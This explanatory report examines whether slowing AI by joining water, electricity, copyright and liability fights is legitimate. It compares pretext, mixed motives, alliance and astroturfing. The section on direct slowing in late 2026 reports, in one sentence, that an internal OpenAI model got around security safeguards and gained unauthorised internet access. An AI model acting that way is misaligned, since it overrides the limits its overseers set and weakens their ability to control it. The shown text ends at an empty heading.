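# Slowing AI through environmental, copyright and liability fights: legitimacy and the risk of backfire

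## What indirect slowing is and who has proposed it

Some people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have proposed slowing its development by joining fights over other issues. Residents in many parts of the United States object to data centers' use of water and electricity. Writers and artists object when companies train AI on their work without asking or paying. Some families blame chatbots for injuries to their users. If any of these groups wins in court or in a legislature, the companies that build the most capable AI may have to move more slowly. People worried about catastrophe may care more about that delay than about the original complaint.

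In this report, *indirect slowing* means delaying AI by backing complaints about something else, such as water, electricity, copyright or product injury. *Direct slowing* means limits that openly target frontier AI because it is dangerous, such as a negotiated pause or a licensing rule. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of training them. A *grievance* is a complaint about a harm other than catastrophe, made by people who say they suffer it. *Redress* is the compensation, repair or rule change that would address the grievance.

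AI safety advocates have proposed the indirect route. Their main concern is that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, including loss of human control. Developers train a modern model on huge amounts of data and cannot fully inspect what it has learned. Safety advocates worry that a system more capable than its makers could pursue aims nobody chose, and that people might then be unable to correct it or switch it off. Many think researchers could solve this problem, but not before such systems arrive. LessWrong's *Slowing Down AI*, an index of posts on a forum where much of this debate took place, accordingly defines the aim as more time for safety research and governance.

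### How each fight might cause delay

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together in data centers for weeks or months, and companies need more chips to run it for customers afterwards. A *data center moratorium*, a temporary legal ban on approving or building new data centers, limits how much computing power companies can add. This makes training runs later or smaller, provided the companies cannot build somewhere else.

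Copyright suits could restrict the text and images from the web and books that companies use to train models. If courts ruled that companies need a licence for each work, they would have to negotiate, pay or drop the material, and a model trained on less data would probably be less capable. Liability suits could make companies more cautious about releasing products. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* notes that child-safety advocates worry that chatbots will worsen teenagers' mental health. Every award to an injured user raises the expected cost of releasing a chatbot, so a company that faces many awards might test for longer or hold products back. This would delay releases, but it would slow training only if lower revenue made the next model harder to pay for.

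Critics object to the tactic on three grounds. They say it is in bad faith, because an advocate who campaigns about water or royalties but is motivated by extinction risk misleads the public and uses the people who hold the grievance. They say it is poorly targeted, because a model trained with clean power and paid-for books is as dangerous as one trained without them. They also say it could *backfire*, making limits on dangerous AI harder to win than if nobody had used it. Defenders reply that the harms are real, that the people who suffer them deserve redress whoever helps them, and that coalitions have always included people with different motives.

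### The forum proposals of 2022

In 2022, few people advocated slowing AI directly, even among those who took the danger seriously. A contributor to the forum thread *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, looking back at a proposal from a year earlier, recalled that most people at the time thought slowing AI was impossible or undesirable. The subject came up in scattered posts on LessWrong, with lc's "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like" in April and "Ways to buy time" in November.

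Users in two forum discussions considered using the law to slow AI development. In *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed*, one suggested paying for artists' copyright suits. On 10 December 2022, thehalliard (2022) asked a similar question in *How promising are legal avenues to restrict AI training data?*, describing it as a naive question from a newcomer. thehalliard suggested that lawmakers might require anyone who scrapes the internet to leave out people who refuse consent. Even if few people refused, keeping their data out or removing it later could be costly, which could "at least buy time". This is a clear example of indirect slowing because thehalliard had asked how to limit or delay the power of AI systems, and privacy was only a means to do so. One respondent cast doubt on the idea, saying that website owners could already post a standard file asking scrapers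 to stay away, and imagined that big companies respected it.

Twelve days later Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), the fullest early treatment of the wider subject. She complained that people who feared extinction from AI had spent about fifteen years on the hugely ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence while dismissing the simpler option of not building a dangerous one. She professed no strong view on whether anyone should adopt any particular measure, though her first guess was a strong "probably", and she wanted people to think before they ruled out the whole class.

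She used "slowing down" to mean three things: a general fall in the speed of AI progress, for instance because funding declined; a shift of effort from riskier to safer work; and a halt to some categories of work until researchers could be confident of their safety. She also collected the reasons she had heard against trying. Slowing AI in the United States might give the lead to less careful developers elsewhere, and worldwide coordination looked extremely difficult. Campaigning for delay would antagonise friends in the AI companies, whose goodwill had strategic value. Some people thought the effort futile because it would delay AI by only a few years.

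Grace countered that societies routinely hold back technologies that have economic value. Her examples included nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and strep A vaccines, for which the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. She also argued that people tend to dismiss a regulation as worthless if it would not stop every dangerous project. That point supports the indirect route more than anything else in the essay, because a lawsuit or a local building ban can cause only partial delay.

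But Grace did not propose the indirect route. Her list of possible measures includes persuading researchers and funders to stop, agreeing on precautions at laboratories, and regulating the production and trade of chips. It does not mention water, electricity or copyright. The nearest item is getting people to stop without convincing them, "through negotiation, payments, public reproof, or other activistic means". She also regretted that her colleagues tended to consider slowing only under other names instead of aiming at it directly. Anyone who uses her essay to argue for indirect slowing has to add the case for the indirect route themselves. One later reviewer of the essay did, judging that an alliance with people who cared little about extinction could gain ground and was probably right to form, though allies find it hard to keep their beliefs distinct.

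### Ellen's plan of September 2023

The most developed proposal came from Remmelt Ellen, an organiser in the AI safety community, who drafted it for a funder and published a version without the project's details. Its immediate aim was to help creative workers enforce existing law against companies that had scraped their books, art and photographs. Ellen wrote that American creatives had already filed six class actions, but that nobody had sued in the European Union, where he thought the case was stronger. He relied on a European rule that exceptions for text and data mining may not prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. He also cited a prediction market that gave a 24 percent chance that copyright law would make training generative AI on crawled art illegal in the United States in 2027.

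Ellen proposed copyright as a template for other legal fights. He divided what AI companies depend on into data, workers, uses and computing power, and matched a body of law to each. Employment and whistleblowing law could protect workers whom companies underpaid or misled. Tort law, which lets injured people claim damages, could address harmful uses, as could product-safety and false-advertising law. Environmental regulation could restrict polluting computation. Safety advocates would provide money, and communities already organising against these harms would provide the complaints, the plaintiffs and most of the labor.

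He gave several reasons for preferring courts to new legislation. New laws might take a year or two to pass, and companies would lobby to weaken them, whereas a company that is sued can only try not to lose. Courts decide whether a specific act caused specific damage, so the parties don't have to settle their ideological disagreements about AI first. His model was the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation that had fought coal plants one at a time over whatever violations it could find. He also hoped that funding without conditions might ease a feud between AI ethics and AI safety. Researchers in AI ethics, who study present harms such as exploitation and bias, resented how much money went to AI safety and how little went to those harms.

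Readers objected immediately. One pointed out that creatives might happily settle for royalties, which would do nothing to prevent extinction. Matthew Barnett, another critic, had warned that poorly aimed rules could lock in a worse regulatory regime. Another reader noted that a lost case can set a precedent that weakens the law. Ellen accepted this and said it was a reason to prepare the European case carefully. The sharpest exchange was with a reader who wanted resources to go to a global moratorium on the most advanced AI, because appeals could prolong a lawsuit until it no longer mattered. Ellen thought a moratorium would take longer, since governments had needed from 1946 to 1968 to reach a nuclear non-proliferation treaty, while many lawsuits could run at once with only a few parties to each. He supported an indefinite pause in principle but considered it a desperate gamble to rely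 on getting one.

Ellen told an audience of safety advocates that he expected the strategic benefits to persuade them, and that those benefits alone justified some funding. He himself saw present exploitation and eventual extinction as stages of the same process. It would therefore be too simple to say that he was concealing his motives.

### The data center moratorium movement

The broadest campaign to restrict AI's physical growth began with the environmental group Food & Water Watch. In October 2025 it called for a complete halt to the approval and construction of data centers, and its staff described it in *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025) as probably the first national organisation to do so. On 8 December it sent Congress a letter, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), signed by more than 230 groups, asking for a national moratorium until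 regulations could "fully protect our communities, our families, our environment and our health".

The signatories objected mainly to data centers' use of resources and their effect on electricity bills. They wrote that if the number of data centers tripled in five years, the facilities would use as much electricity as about 30 million households and as much water as 18.5 million. They also wrote that electricity rates rose 21.3 percent between 2021 and 2024, and blamed the rise largely on data centers. Their concerns about AI itself were lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration, and they did not mention loss of human control. The signatories included Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth, Physicians for Social Responsibility, a Green Party committee, riverkeepers, church groups and an Iowa group named 100 Grannies, but no organisation recognisable as an AI safety group.

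Local governments had begun passing data center moratoriums before the letter. By the end of 2025, towns and cities in at least 14 states had passed them, according to Truthout's *As Towns and Cities Fight Off Data Centers, Calls Grow* (2025). Senator Bernie Sanders had also endorsed a national moratorium by then, and he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later put it into a bill. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) counts at least 100 localities that had approved pauses by late July 2026. Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt one project with strong local support.

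New York then became the first state to act when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause on 14 July of up to a year on state environmental permits for data centers that use at least 50 megawatts. During the pause, officials are to study effects on the grid, water, air quality and climate goals, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

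The movement has grown since October. In Oregon, Governor Tina Kotek asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, a request that DCD treats as effectively a moratorium in *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*. Of the 34 candidates who won governor's races in November, 12 backed bans or moratoriums, according to Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). In *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, Thomas (2026) nevertheless warned against reading the results as the end of the building boom. In early December, the city council of Denton, Texas, approved a 90-day pause, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. A New York bill with strict rules for data centers was also on its way to Governor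 Hochul, according to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*.

Support for a moratorium grew quickly in New Mexico. When Representative Micaela Lara Cadena and three colleagues proposed a statewide one in July, other legislators told them it was "dead on arrival", she recalled in KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Governor-elect Deb Haaland adopted the idea in September and has promised to order a pause on her first day in office. As in AI safety, there is suspicion about allies' motives. Lara Cadena now suspects that some of her new allies, who had helped bring a large data center project to the state, joined the cause to dilute it.

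### What safety advocates are known to have done

Proposals for indirect slowing are easier to find than evidence that anyone has carried it out. The 2022 forum posts show that individuals floated the idea of using copyright and privacy law for delay, and Ellen's plan shows that one advocate sought money for it, but neither shows that anyone paid for a lawsuit. Ellen did continue to publicise the litigation, though this is different from funding it. LessWrong lists his posts on fifteen suits against OpenAI in March 2024 and on a map of forty American copyright suits a year later.

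The clearest documented cooperation was a public march past AI companies' London offices, where the campaign group PauseAI joined groups with other complaints. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that they did not agree on everything. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that he listed their separate concerns as safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art and human dignity, and said they had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down.

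Nothing in the December letter suggests that safety advocates started or steer the data center movement. Defenders of the industry who suspect a hidden sponsor mostly blame Chinese influence operations, and Brookings answers that the public concern about electricity rates, water and the environment is genuine. Still, local grievances and worry about AI overlap more than the letter might suggest. In a CBS News exit poll, voters who thought AI does more harm than good opposed a data center in their community, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one.

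### Direct slowing in late 2026

Ellen turned to lawsuits partly because an agreed pause looked out of reach. Three years later, developers are slowing some of their own work and asking for legal limits. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that safety and security concerns were the reason. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

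Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research that would make future models more capable. Amodei meant this as a first measure to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far a superintelligent system may exceed human abilities, with safeguards in place before each new threshold.

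These slowdowns are modest so far. Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks, while New York's permit pause may last a year. Smaller-scale research also continues during Anthropic's delay, as Amodei acknowledged in notes that UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) summarises. He thinks voluntary steps by single companies are not enough, and he has set out principles for a federal law that would require testing and let a regulator block the release of a model it finds too dangerous. Such a law would be direct slowing in the full sense, but in December 2026 it was still only a proposal. The developers' change of position therefore weakens the claim that only an indirect route is open. But an advocate who doubts that Congress will act, or that companies will keep their promises under competition, can still make a version of Ellen's argument.

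## How a pretext differs from mixed motives and alliance

Suppose someone who fears catastrophe from AI speaks at a county hearing against a data center's use of water. They may not care about the water at all, they may care about both the water and the catastrophe, or they may be there to support neighbors who care about the water. These cases look the same to an observer, so anyone who alleges bad faith has to say which one they mean and how they would know.

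A *pretext* is a stated reason that does not motivate the speaker, offered to hide the one that does. A pretext can be true. An employer who wants to get rid of a union organiser may complain, accurately, that he was late twice. Her complaint is a pretext because she would have overlooked the lateness in anyone else.

A person has *mixed motives* when they have two or more real reasons for the same act, whether or not they state them all. Remmelt Ellen had mixed motives when he sought money for creative workers' lawsuits, because he objected to their exploitation and also feared extinction. Many ordinary opponents of data centers have mixed motives too. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes land-use fights as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, an essay on the security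 writer Bruce Schneier's website, treats the local complaints as legitimate and adds that, for some people, opposing a data center may feel like the only tangible way to register concern about AI. A resident who resents both her electricity bill and the technology isn't using the bill as a pretext. If an unstated second motive were enough to prove bad faith, much of the movement would be acting in bad faith.

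In an *alliance*, groups with different aims support the same measure without having to share each other's reasons. PauseAI, for example, marched in London beside people who had come about art or labor. Allies can disagree about whether they have won. If a developer moves its project to another state, the neighbors get what they wanted, but an ally worried about the world's total computing power gains little.

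*Opportunism* means taking up a cause because it is useful at the moment, and being ready to drop it when it no longer is. An opportunist may be open about this. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) supports a moratorium but says it "isn't the end goal" but leverage for democratic control of AI. Karpf is equally open in *The data center bankshot*. He would not put data centers' energy use among his ten biggest worries about AI. He backs local opposition because he thinks it slows the stream of announcements that keeps investors excited, and he expects the people who run AI companies to lose political power once the investment bubble bursts. "AI isn't primarily a zoning issue", he writes, but local officials may listen when Congress will not.

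*Astroturfing* is sponsored action made to look like grassroots action. It hides a sponsor, whereas a pretext hides a motive. Media Manipulation Casebook defines it as established political groups impersonating grassroots movements. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* defines it more narrowly, as a disinformation campaign in which a central organiser coordinates participants who pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently. PPC Land points out that the message itself may be accurate, because the deception lies in concealing who pays. So a donor does not astroturf merely by giving money to an existing residents' group. The donor would have to direct the campaign while the participants passed it off as spontaneous.

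People make this accusation far more often than they prove it. After hundreds of people in Box Elder County, Utah, protested against a planned 40,000-acre data center, its lead investor, Kevin O'Leary, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. Richards (2026) reports in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* that O'Leary later admitted he had no evidence and now faces a defamation suit. A hidden sponsor is also unlikely to explain most of the opposition, because it is so broad. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 61 percent of American adults opposed data centers in their area, as did 54 percent of Republicans, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

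Critics of the industry make the same charge. *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* (Jackson and Totoni, 2026) cites an investigation alleging that Build American AI, a political committee that campaigns for data centers, runs several fake accounts on X. If this is true, it is astroturfing in the strict sense, because the supporters do not exist.

Humans First is harder to classify. The group took a bus more than 8,000 miles around the United States to protest against data centers. According to *قواعد ترامب تصطدم بعمالقة التقنية وتناهض «الذكاء الفائق»*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, activists from the left and right founded the group together to regulate technology, and it later became conservative. Curtis (2026), in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*, treats the conservative label as a front.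 But a group can change its politics without deceiving anyone. To show astroturfing, a critic would need evidence that a sponsor directs the group and that its leaders conceal this from the people who join.

### Four tests

Four questions help to tell these kinds of conduct apart.

One test is **whether the speaker believes the complaint is true**. It detects liars, as well as people who neither know nor care whether the complaint is true, whom the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitters. *On Bullshit* (2020), a blog post about his book of the same name, reproduces a passage in which he argues that a liar must have a view about the truth in order to contradict it. A bullshitter picks or invents statements because they serve a purpose. The belief test cannot detect the employer in the lateness example, since her complaint is accurate.

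The **independence** test is whether the speaker would back the complaint even if it did nothing to slow AI. In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to people who dismissed his ideas about superintelligence because he had no PhD. Nobody had objected to the missing degree when he wrote about human rationality, so he concluded that it was not their real reason. Similarly, one could check whether an advocate who objects to a data center's water use also objects to a bottling plant that uses as much.

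A strict version of this test is too harsh, because reasons can add up. Suppose a campaign would take ten weekends of an advocate's time, and she would give six to protect the wells and seven to delay AI. Her two reasons together are enough for her to join, but neither is enough by itself. She would stay at home if the campaign did not slow AI, even though the wells are nearly half of her motive. It is fairer to ask whether she would do anything for the wells alone, such as sign a petition.

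**Would the speaker act the same way if everyone knew the reason?** This disclosure test detects plans that work only because someone doesn't know the reason for them. It goes back to Immanuel Kant, who argued in Appendix 2 of *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a maxim, the general rule on which someone acts, must be wrong if revealing it would defeat its aim. One of his examples is a large state that intends to absorb a small neighbor but cannot announce this, because other small states would unite against it.

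Kant's principle is narrower than the disclosure test in that it concerns the maxim of an act and not the actual motives behind it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains. Someone could therefore satisfy it while keeping a motive private. The principle can rule out a maxim, but one that survives publicity may still be unjust. A state strong enough to fear nobody, for example, could announce its plan to absorb the neighbor and still carry it out.

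A plan that fails the test can also be innocent. The encyclopedia's example is a police raid on a mafia, which would be useless if the police published the date. It matters whose ignorance the plan depends on. An advocate who doesn't tell a company which lawsuit comes next is relying on an opponent's ignorance, but if she hides from her fellow plaintiffs that she will oppose any settlement, she is relying on the ignorance of people who trust her.

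The **remedy** test is whether the speaker would stop objecting once the harm was repaired. It detects complaints that stand in for something else. Yudkowsky's example is Eric Drexler. People responded to Drexler's early writing on nanotechnology by demanding technical details and a doctorate. He spent six years producing both, and Yudkowsky never heard that those people changed their minds.

If a company switches to recycled water, an advocate with mixed motives should stop complaining about water, but she may honestly keep opposing the data center because of what it will train. She fails the test for pretext only if she keeps complaining about water or replaces that complaint with whatever new one is available.

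Asking people these questions will not settle much. Yudkowsky thinks that someone who searches for a justification often finds one that was not the real cause, so even a sincere answer can be wrong. Others might have a principled reason to answer falsely. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that secrecy could make an otherwise wrong act right, and that people who believed this should keep the belief fairly secret. Conduct is better evidence, such as what an advocate did about water before AI became an issue and what she does after the company fixes the problem. Yudkowsky also warns that arguments degenerate quickly once people start psychoanalysing each other in public.

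### Paying artists to sue

*Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed* proposed, among other things, paying for a suit by artists against OpenAI, whose image generator DALL-E 2 had been trained on their work. This would follow the example of Peter Thiel, the technology investor who funded lawsuits against the gossip site Gawker. The poster assumed that gains in AI capability leave less time for safety research, and argued that a well-funded suit would be more likely to set a precedent requiring companies to license their training data, which would slow them down.

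The proposal narrowly passes the belief test. The poster reported that some artists felt DALL-E 2 had violated their rights, but did not claim to know that it had. A supporter argued that if the program flooded the market with images in an artist's distinctive style, the style would lose value. Another commenter answered that nobody can copyright a style. The supporter conceded that the Supreme Court might rule either way, and saw this as a reason to spend money on better arguments. Funding an arguable case on behalf of people who believe in it is not lying. A commenter elsewhere in the thread condemned "proposed lies", but the post does not propose saying anything false.

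The post fails the independence test. Its whole argument starts from the goal of slowing AI and leads to the lawsuit, and the artists appear only because they have a legal claim. One reader supported licensing for a different reason. He wanted anyone who ran a copy of his soul to need his permission first, and he expected licensing to move AI capabilities to other groups without slowing them overall. His reason is odd, but it passes the test because it doesn't depend on slowing AI.

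The poster explained the aim on a public forum but did not say whether the artists or the court would learn who was paying and why. The disclosure test therefore can't be applied until somebody carries out the plan. The arrangement would be an alliance if the funder told the artists everything and they still accepted the money, but a pretext if the funder claimed to be acting out of love of art.

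The remedy test shows where the interests of such allies would conflict. If the artists settled for royalties, as a reader of Ellen's plan expected creatives to do, the funder would get no precedent and very little delay. A commenter in the licensing thread objected to the whole approach, writing that anyone who wanted to ban such models should say so: "Indirectly banning them is evil." That objection applies even to a funder who tells the artists the truth, so it covers more than bad faith.

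*How promising are legal avenues to restrict AI training data* includes a variant with no funder, in which a respondent suggested that Europeans could use data protection law to ask what data an AI system holds about them and then demand that the data be deleted. The complainant and the person who wants delay may be the same person, so the tests would apply to one person's reasons and no ally could be misled.

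### A clause in a county ban

A LessWrong post from June 2026 proposed taking the fight over AI to local government. Its author had been campaigning for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, but expected one new member of a weak Congress to achieve little directly. Data centers had angered a great many people. The author did not think a moratorium was good policy, but could tolerate parts of one if it strengthened the bloc opposed to AI and gave safety advocates a stake in that bloc.

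The post illustrates this with an imagined conversation. The author asks a relative on a county commission to add a clause to her data center ban. The clause would forbid AI companies to ship untested models to the county. She wonders whether that is a matter for the state. The author doesn't mind if it is, because a legal fight over the clause would make people think about what an untested model is.

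Whether a speaker believes the complaint depends on what it is taken to mean. The author noted that many people think data centers are about to take all their energy and water, and that safety advocates believe this too, "for more doom-related reasons". A resident who says it is thinking of her well and her next electricity bill, while a safety advocate may be thinking of a future in which AI systems no longer under human control use up the resources people need. A speaker who repeated the complaint at a hearing, believing it only in the second sense but knowing the audience would take it in the first, would mislead people without saying anything the speaker thought was false.

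The author fails the independence test by their own account, since they value the moratorium for the bloc it builds. They would also fail the remedy test if they campaigned on water, because a cleaner data center would not address their concern. But the clause itself is a form of direct slowing. It is an explicit request to limit untested models, so there is no false reason to expose.

The commissioner in the story knows what the author wants, so disclosure to her is not a problem. But the author also suggested putting such clauses into statewide ballot measures. Most people might not know or think about the clause, and the author said this was fine as long as it pointed in the same direction as the ban. The author would not be hiding the clause, since voters could read the text, but the plan relies on their inattention, which is the closest it comes to bad faith. Otherwise it is an openly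 opportunistic alliance in which each side gets a provision it wants.

### Three advocates at one hearing

Invented cases can specify facts that are unclear in real proposals. Anna, Ben and Clara all fear catastrophe from AI, and each tells the same county hearing that a proposed data center will lower the water level in local wells. None of them would have come if the project had been a bottling plant.

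Anna has read the evidence and believes the claim. She tells anyone who asks that she came because of AI. Ben has read a survey showing that the wells are safe, but he lies and says they aren't. He runs a well-known campaign against AI, so everyone in the room knows why he is there. Clara took the claim from a leaflet and has never wondered whether it is true. She introduces herself as a resident worried about water, and would keep quiet if her neighbors knew her real concern. After the hearing, the company agrees to use only recycled water.

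| Test | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Passes | Fails: he knows the claim is false | Fails: she has no view |
| Independence | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Disclosure | Passes | Passes: his motive is already public | Fails |
| Remedy | Passes: she drops the water claim and opposes the project over AI | Fails: he switches to a false claim about noise | Fails: she goes on repeating the leaflet |

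Ben's case shows why openness about motives is not enough. His neighbors know what he wants, but he still deceives them because they cannot know that he has read the survey. Clara fails every test even if the leaflet happens to be right.

A small change to Clara's case separates indifference to the truth from indifference to the wells. Suppose she checks every figure, because an error would embarrass the campaign, but still cares nothing about the wells and still hides her concern about AI. She now passes the belief test, and a fact-checker would find everything she says about the water accurate, but her complaint is still a pretext in the full sense.

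### Which failures amount to bad faith

*Bad faith* here means trying to win someone's agreement by misleading them about a fact or a reason that matters to their decision. Whether it could ever be justified, for instance to prevent a catastrophe, is a separate moral question.

By this standard, failing the belief test is enough to show bad faith. Ben and the original Clara both fail it, because they present as true something they do not believe, and the hearing relies on it. Failing the disclosure test is bad faith when the people who are not told are being asked for their help or vote and would decide differently if they knew. Merely keeping a plan from an opponent is not bad faith.

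Someone can fail the independence test without acting in bad faith, as Anna's case suggests and an example from Karpf makes clearer. A woman whose harasser posts a fake pornographic image of her will often get it taken down faster by reporting a copyright violation than by reporting harassment. She may not care about copyright, but if the claim is valid, she has deceived nobody, and she would gladly tell the platform her real reason. Failing the test amounts to a pretext only when the speaker also hides their real motive.

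A remedy failure is mostly evidence about the other three, since people who keep changing their complaint probably never cared much about the first one. It becomes bad faith in its own right when an advocate bargains with a promise she doesn't intend to keep. For example, she might tell a company that using recycled water would end her opposition, while intending to fight the project whatever it does. The company would then pay for a new water system because it believed her.

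## The moral charge of bad faith

Clara, in the version where she checks every figure about the wells but hides that she came because of AI, is the hard case for anyone who thinks indirect slowing is dishonest. Nothing she says about the water is false, yet many people would feel that she has wronged her neighbors. The charge against her can be written out as an argument:

1. The advocate gives a reason for the measure that is not their own.
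2. The people who hear that reason rely on it when they decide what to do.
3. The advocate therefore deceives the public and uses the allies who hold the grievance as tools.
4. Deceiving people or using them as tools is wrong even when it brings about something good.
5. So indirect slowing is wrong even if it works.

The conclusion follows only if all the premises are true of the advocate, and some people who back a grievance partly to delay AI do not fit them all.

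### What makes a reason someone's own

A speaker at a hearing can assert several things at once. "The data center will lower the water level in our wells" is a claim about harm. "So the county should refuse the permit" is a verdict, because it implies that the harm is reason enough to refuse. "I came because of my well" is a claim about motive. The speaker can be sincere about the harm but insincere about the verdict or the motive.

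In *Judicial Sincerity*, Schwartzman (2008) asks whether judges must believe the reasons they give in their opinions. His definitions are also useful outside courts. A speaker is sincere if she intends to say what she says and believes it. Candor also requires her to disclose things she could have left out. Schwartzman imagines a judge who thinks that either of two legal reasons would be enough to support a decision. If his opinion gives only one, he is sincere but may not be candid.

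Schwartzman argues that judges owe the public sincerity because the state enforces their decisions. People subject to that force should be able to examine the grounds for it, and they cannot do so if the judge publishes one set of reasons and acts on another. Critics could refute everything in the opinion without addressing the reasons that decided the case. Schwartzman concludes that sincere justification is enough for legitimacy, so judges need not disclose everything, though candor may be desirable.

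A resident at a hearing has much less power than a judge, so her duty is presumably weaker. But she is still asking the county to use the law against somebody. *Micah J. Schwartzman*, a profile of his scholarship, describes his broader view that citizens as well as officials must give public justifications for their political decisions.

On these definitions, the reply that political motives are usually mixed is a good answer to premise 1 in many cases. An advocate who fears AI, but also thinks the threat to the wells would by itself justify refusing the permit, is in the same position as the judge with two sufficient reasons, and the reason she gives is one she holds. The reply fails for an advocate who believes the figures she cites but doesn't think they justify refusal. Andy Masley, a writer who fears catastrophe from AI but disputes most complaints about data centers, thinks residents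 who knew all the costs and benefits would usually choose to allow them. If a safety advocate privately agreed with him and still told the county to refuse a permit because of water, she would be insincere even if all her numbers were right. Mixed motives don't excuse false claims either, since Ben might love the wells and still be lying about them.

How much sincerity to demand is disputed. Neblo (2014), in *Motive Matters*, describes a man who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes black people but defends his position with an argument that reasonable people accept. A weak sincerity rule allows this as long as he believes that the argument doesn't depend on a private creed, and that others could reasonably recognise this and give the argument significant weight. A strong rule requires him to believe that his reasons are the best available among those that citizens can fairly offer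 one another.

A safety advocate who talks only about water will often pass the weak rule and fail the strong one, since she thinks the danger from AI is a much better reason. She can fix this more easily than the man in Neblo's example, by mentioning the danger. He would discredit himself by stating his real reason, but hers is that people might die, which even someone who thinks the danger is imaginary can recognise as a reason.

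### Arguing from premises one does not share

Sometimes the advocate has no view about water, or thinks the complaint is weak, but knows that her listeners take it seriously. She may still argue from their premises. The political philosopher John Rawls called this reasoning from conjecture in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). Someone might tell religious believers, for example, that they can accept toleration because it is among the limits God sets to human liberty. The speaker need not believe in God, because he is offering a reason that believers could hold consistently with their own faith.

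Rawls required that such reasoning be "sincere and not manipulative". The speaker must be open about their intentions and say that they do not assert the premises they argue from. For example, an advocate could tell a farmer that she came because of AI and has no opinion about the aquifer, but that the company's application would let it draw down the aquifer without paying, which he has always said nobody should do. Schwartzman later developed Rawls's idea and answered the objection that such reasoning is insincere.

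Rawls wanted to show people with different basic beliefs that they could all support fair political institutions, and he saw conjecture as a way to clear up misunderstandings about that. Using it to win a vote on a permit stretches the idea, but the condition of openness seems at least as important when the speaker wants something from the listener. Clara does not meet that condition, so she cannot appeal to Rawls.

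Rawls is more helpful to advocates who state both of their reasons. He allowed citizens to bring religious or philosophical doctrines into political debate at any time, provided that in due course they also gave, in good faith, political reasons sufficient to support their position. He thought the abolitionists and the civil rights movement met this requirement, however much they emphasised the religious roots of their views. He also thought it wise for people to volunteer their deeper motives in some disputes. When people argue about public money for church schools, for example, each side may come to doubt the other's commitment to basic constitutional values, and explaining their deeper beliefs can remove the doubt.

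Billingham, in *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, goes further and defends the view that different reasons can justify a law to different citizens. On this view, a coalition in which the farmer wants a moratorium to protect his well and the advocate wants it because of AI is not inferior to one whose members share a reason. Billingham has to answer the objection that this undermines sincerity, but such a coalition can be sincere as long as its members don't present one another's reasons as their own.

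### Whether anyone relies on the reason

Premise 2 is usually true of claims about harm. A county commissioner needs to know whether the wells will run low, and if Ben tells her they will, she may vote accordingly. Premise 2 is less often true of motives. If the commissioner has a hydrologist's report, Clara's reason for pointing her to page 40 makes no difference to the water level.

Many liberal thinkers have not worried much about insincerity, for roughly this reason. Neblo quotes the political theorist Judith Shklar, who called hypocrisy "one of the few vices to bolster liberal democracy". On the view he describes, people who have to defend a policy in public must find reasons that others can accept, and a policy that survives free and fair debate is justified whatever its supporters privately think.

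Neblo thinks this is too lenient, and compares insincerity to tax evasion. Everybody benefits from living among people who argue from reasons they mean. Each person does even better if the others argue sincerely and she secretly doesn't, but if enough people reason this way, public argument stops constraining anyone. Unlike tax evaders, insincere speakers don't even have to worry about being audited. If Neblo is right, Clara may be doing something objectionable even though no one at the hearing relied on her motive, just as one person's tax evasion is objectionable even though it doesn't force a hospital to close. This gives critics a reason to want more openness, but it doesn't show that she deceived the commissioner into a decision.

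Clara's motives matter more to people who have to work with her. A neighbor deciding whether to put money into a joint legal fund will want to know whether she would ever settle, and can't find that out from a hydrologist's report.

### Deceiving the public and using allies

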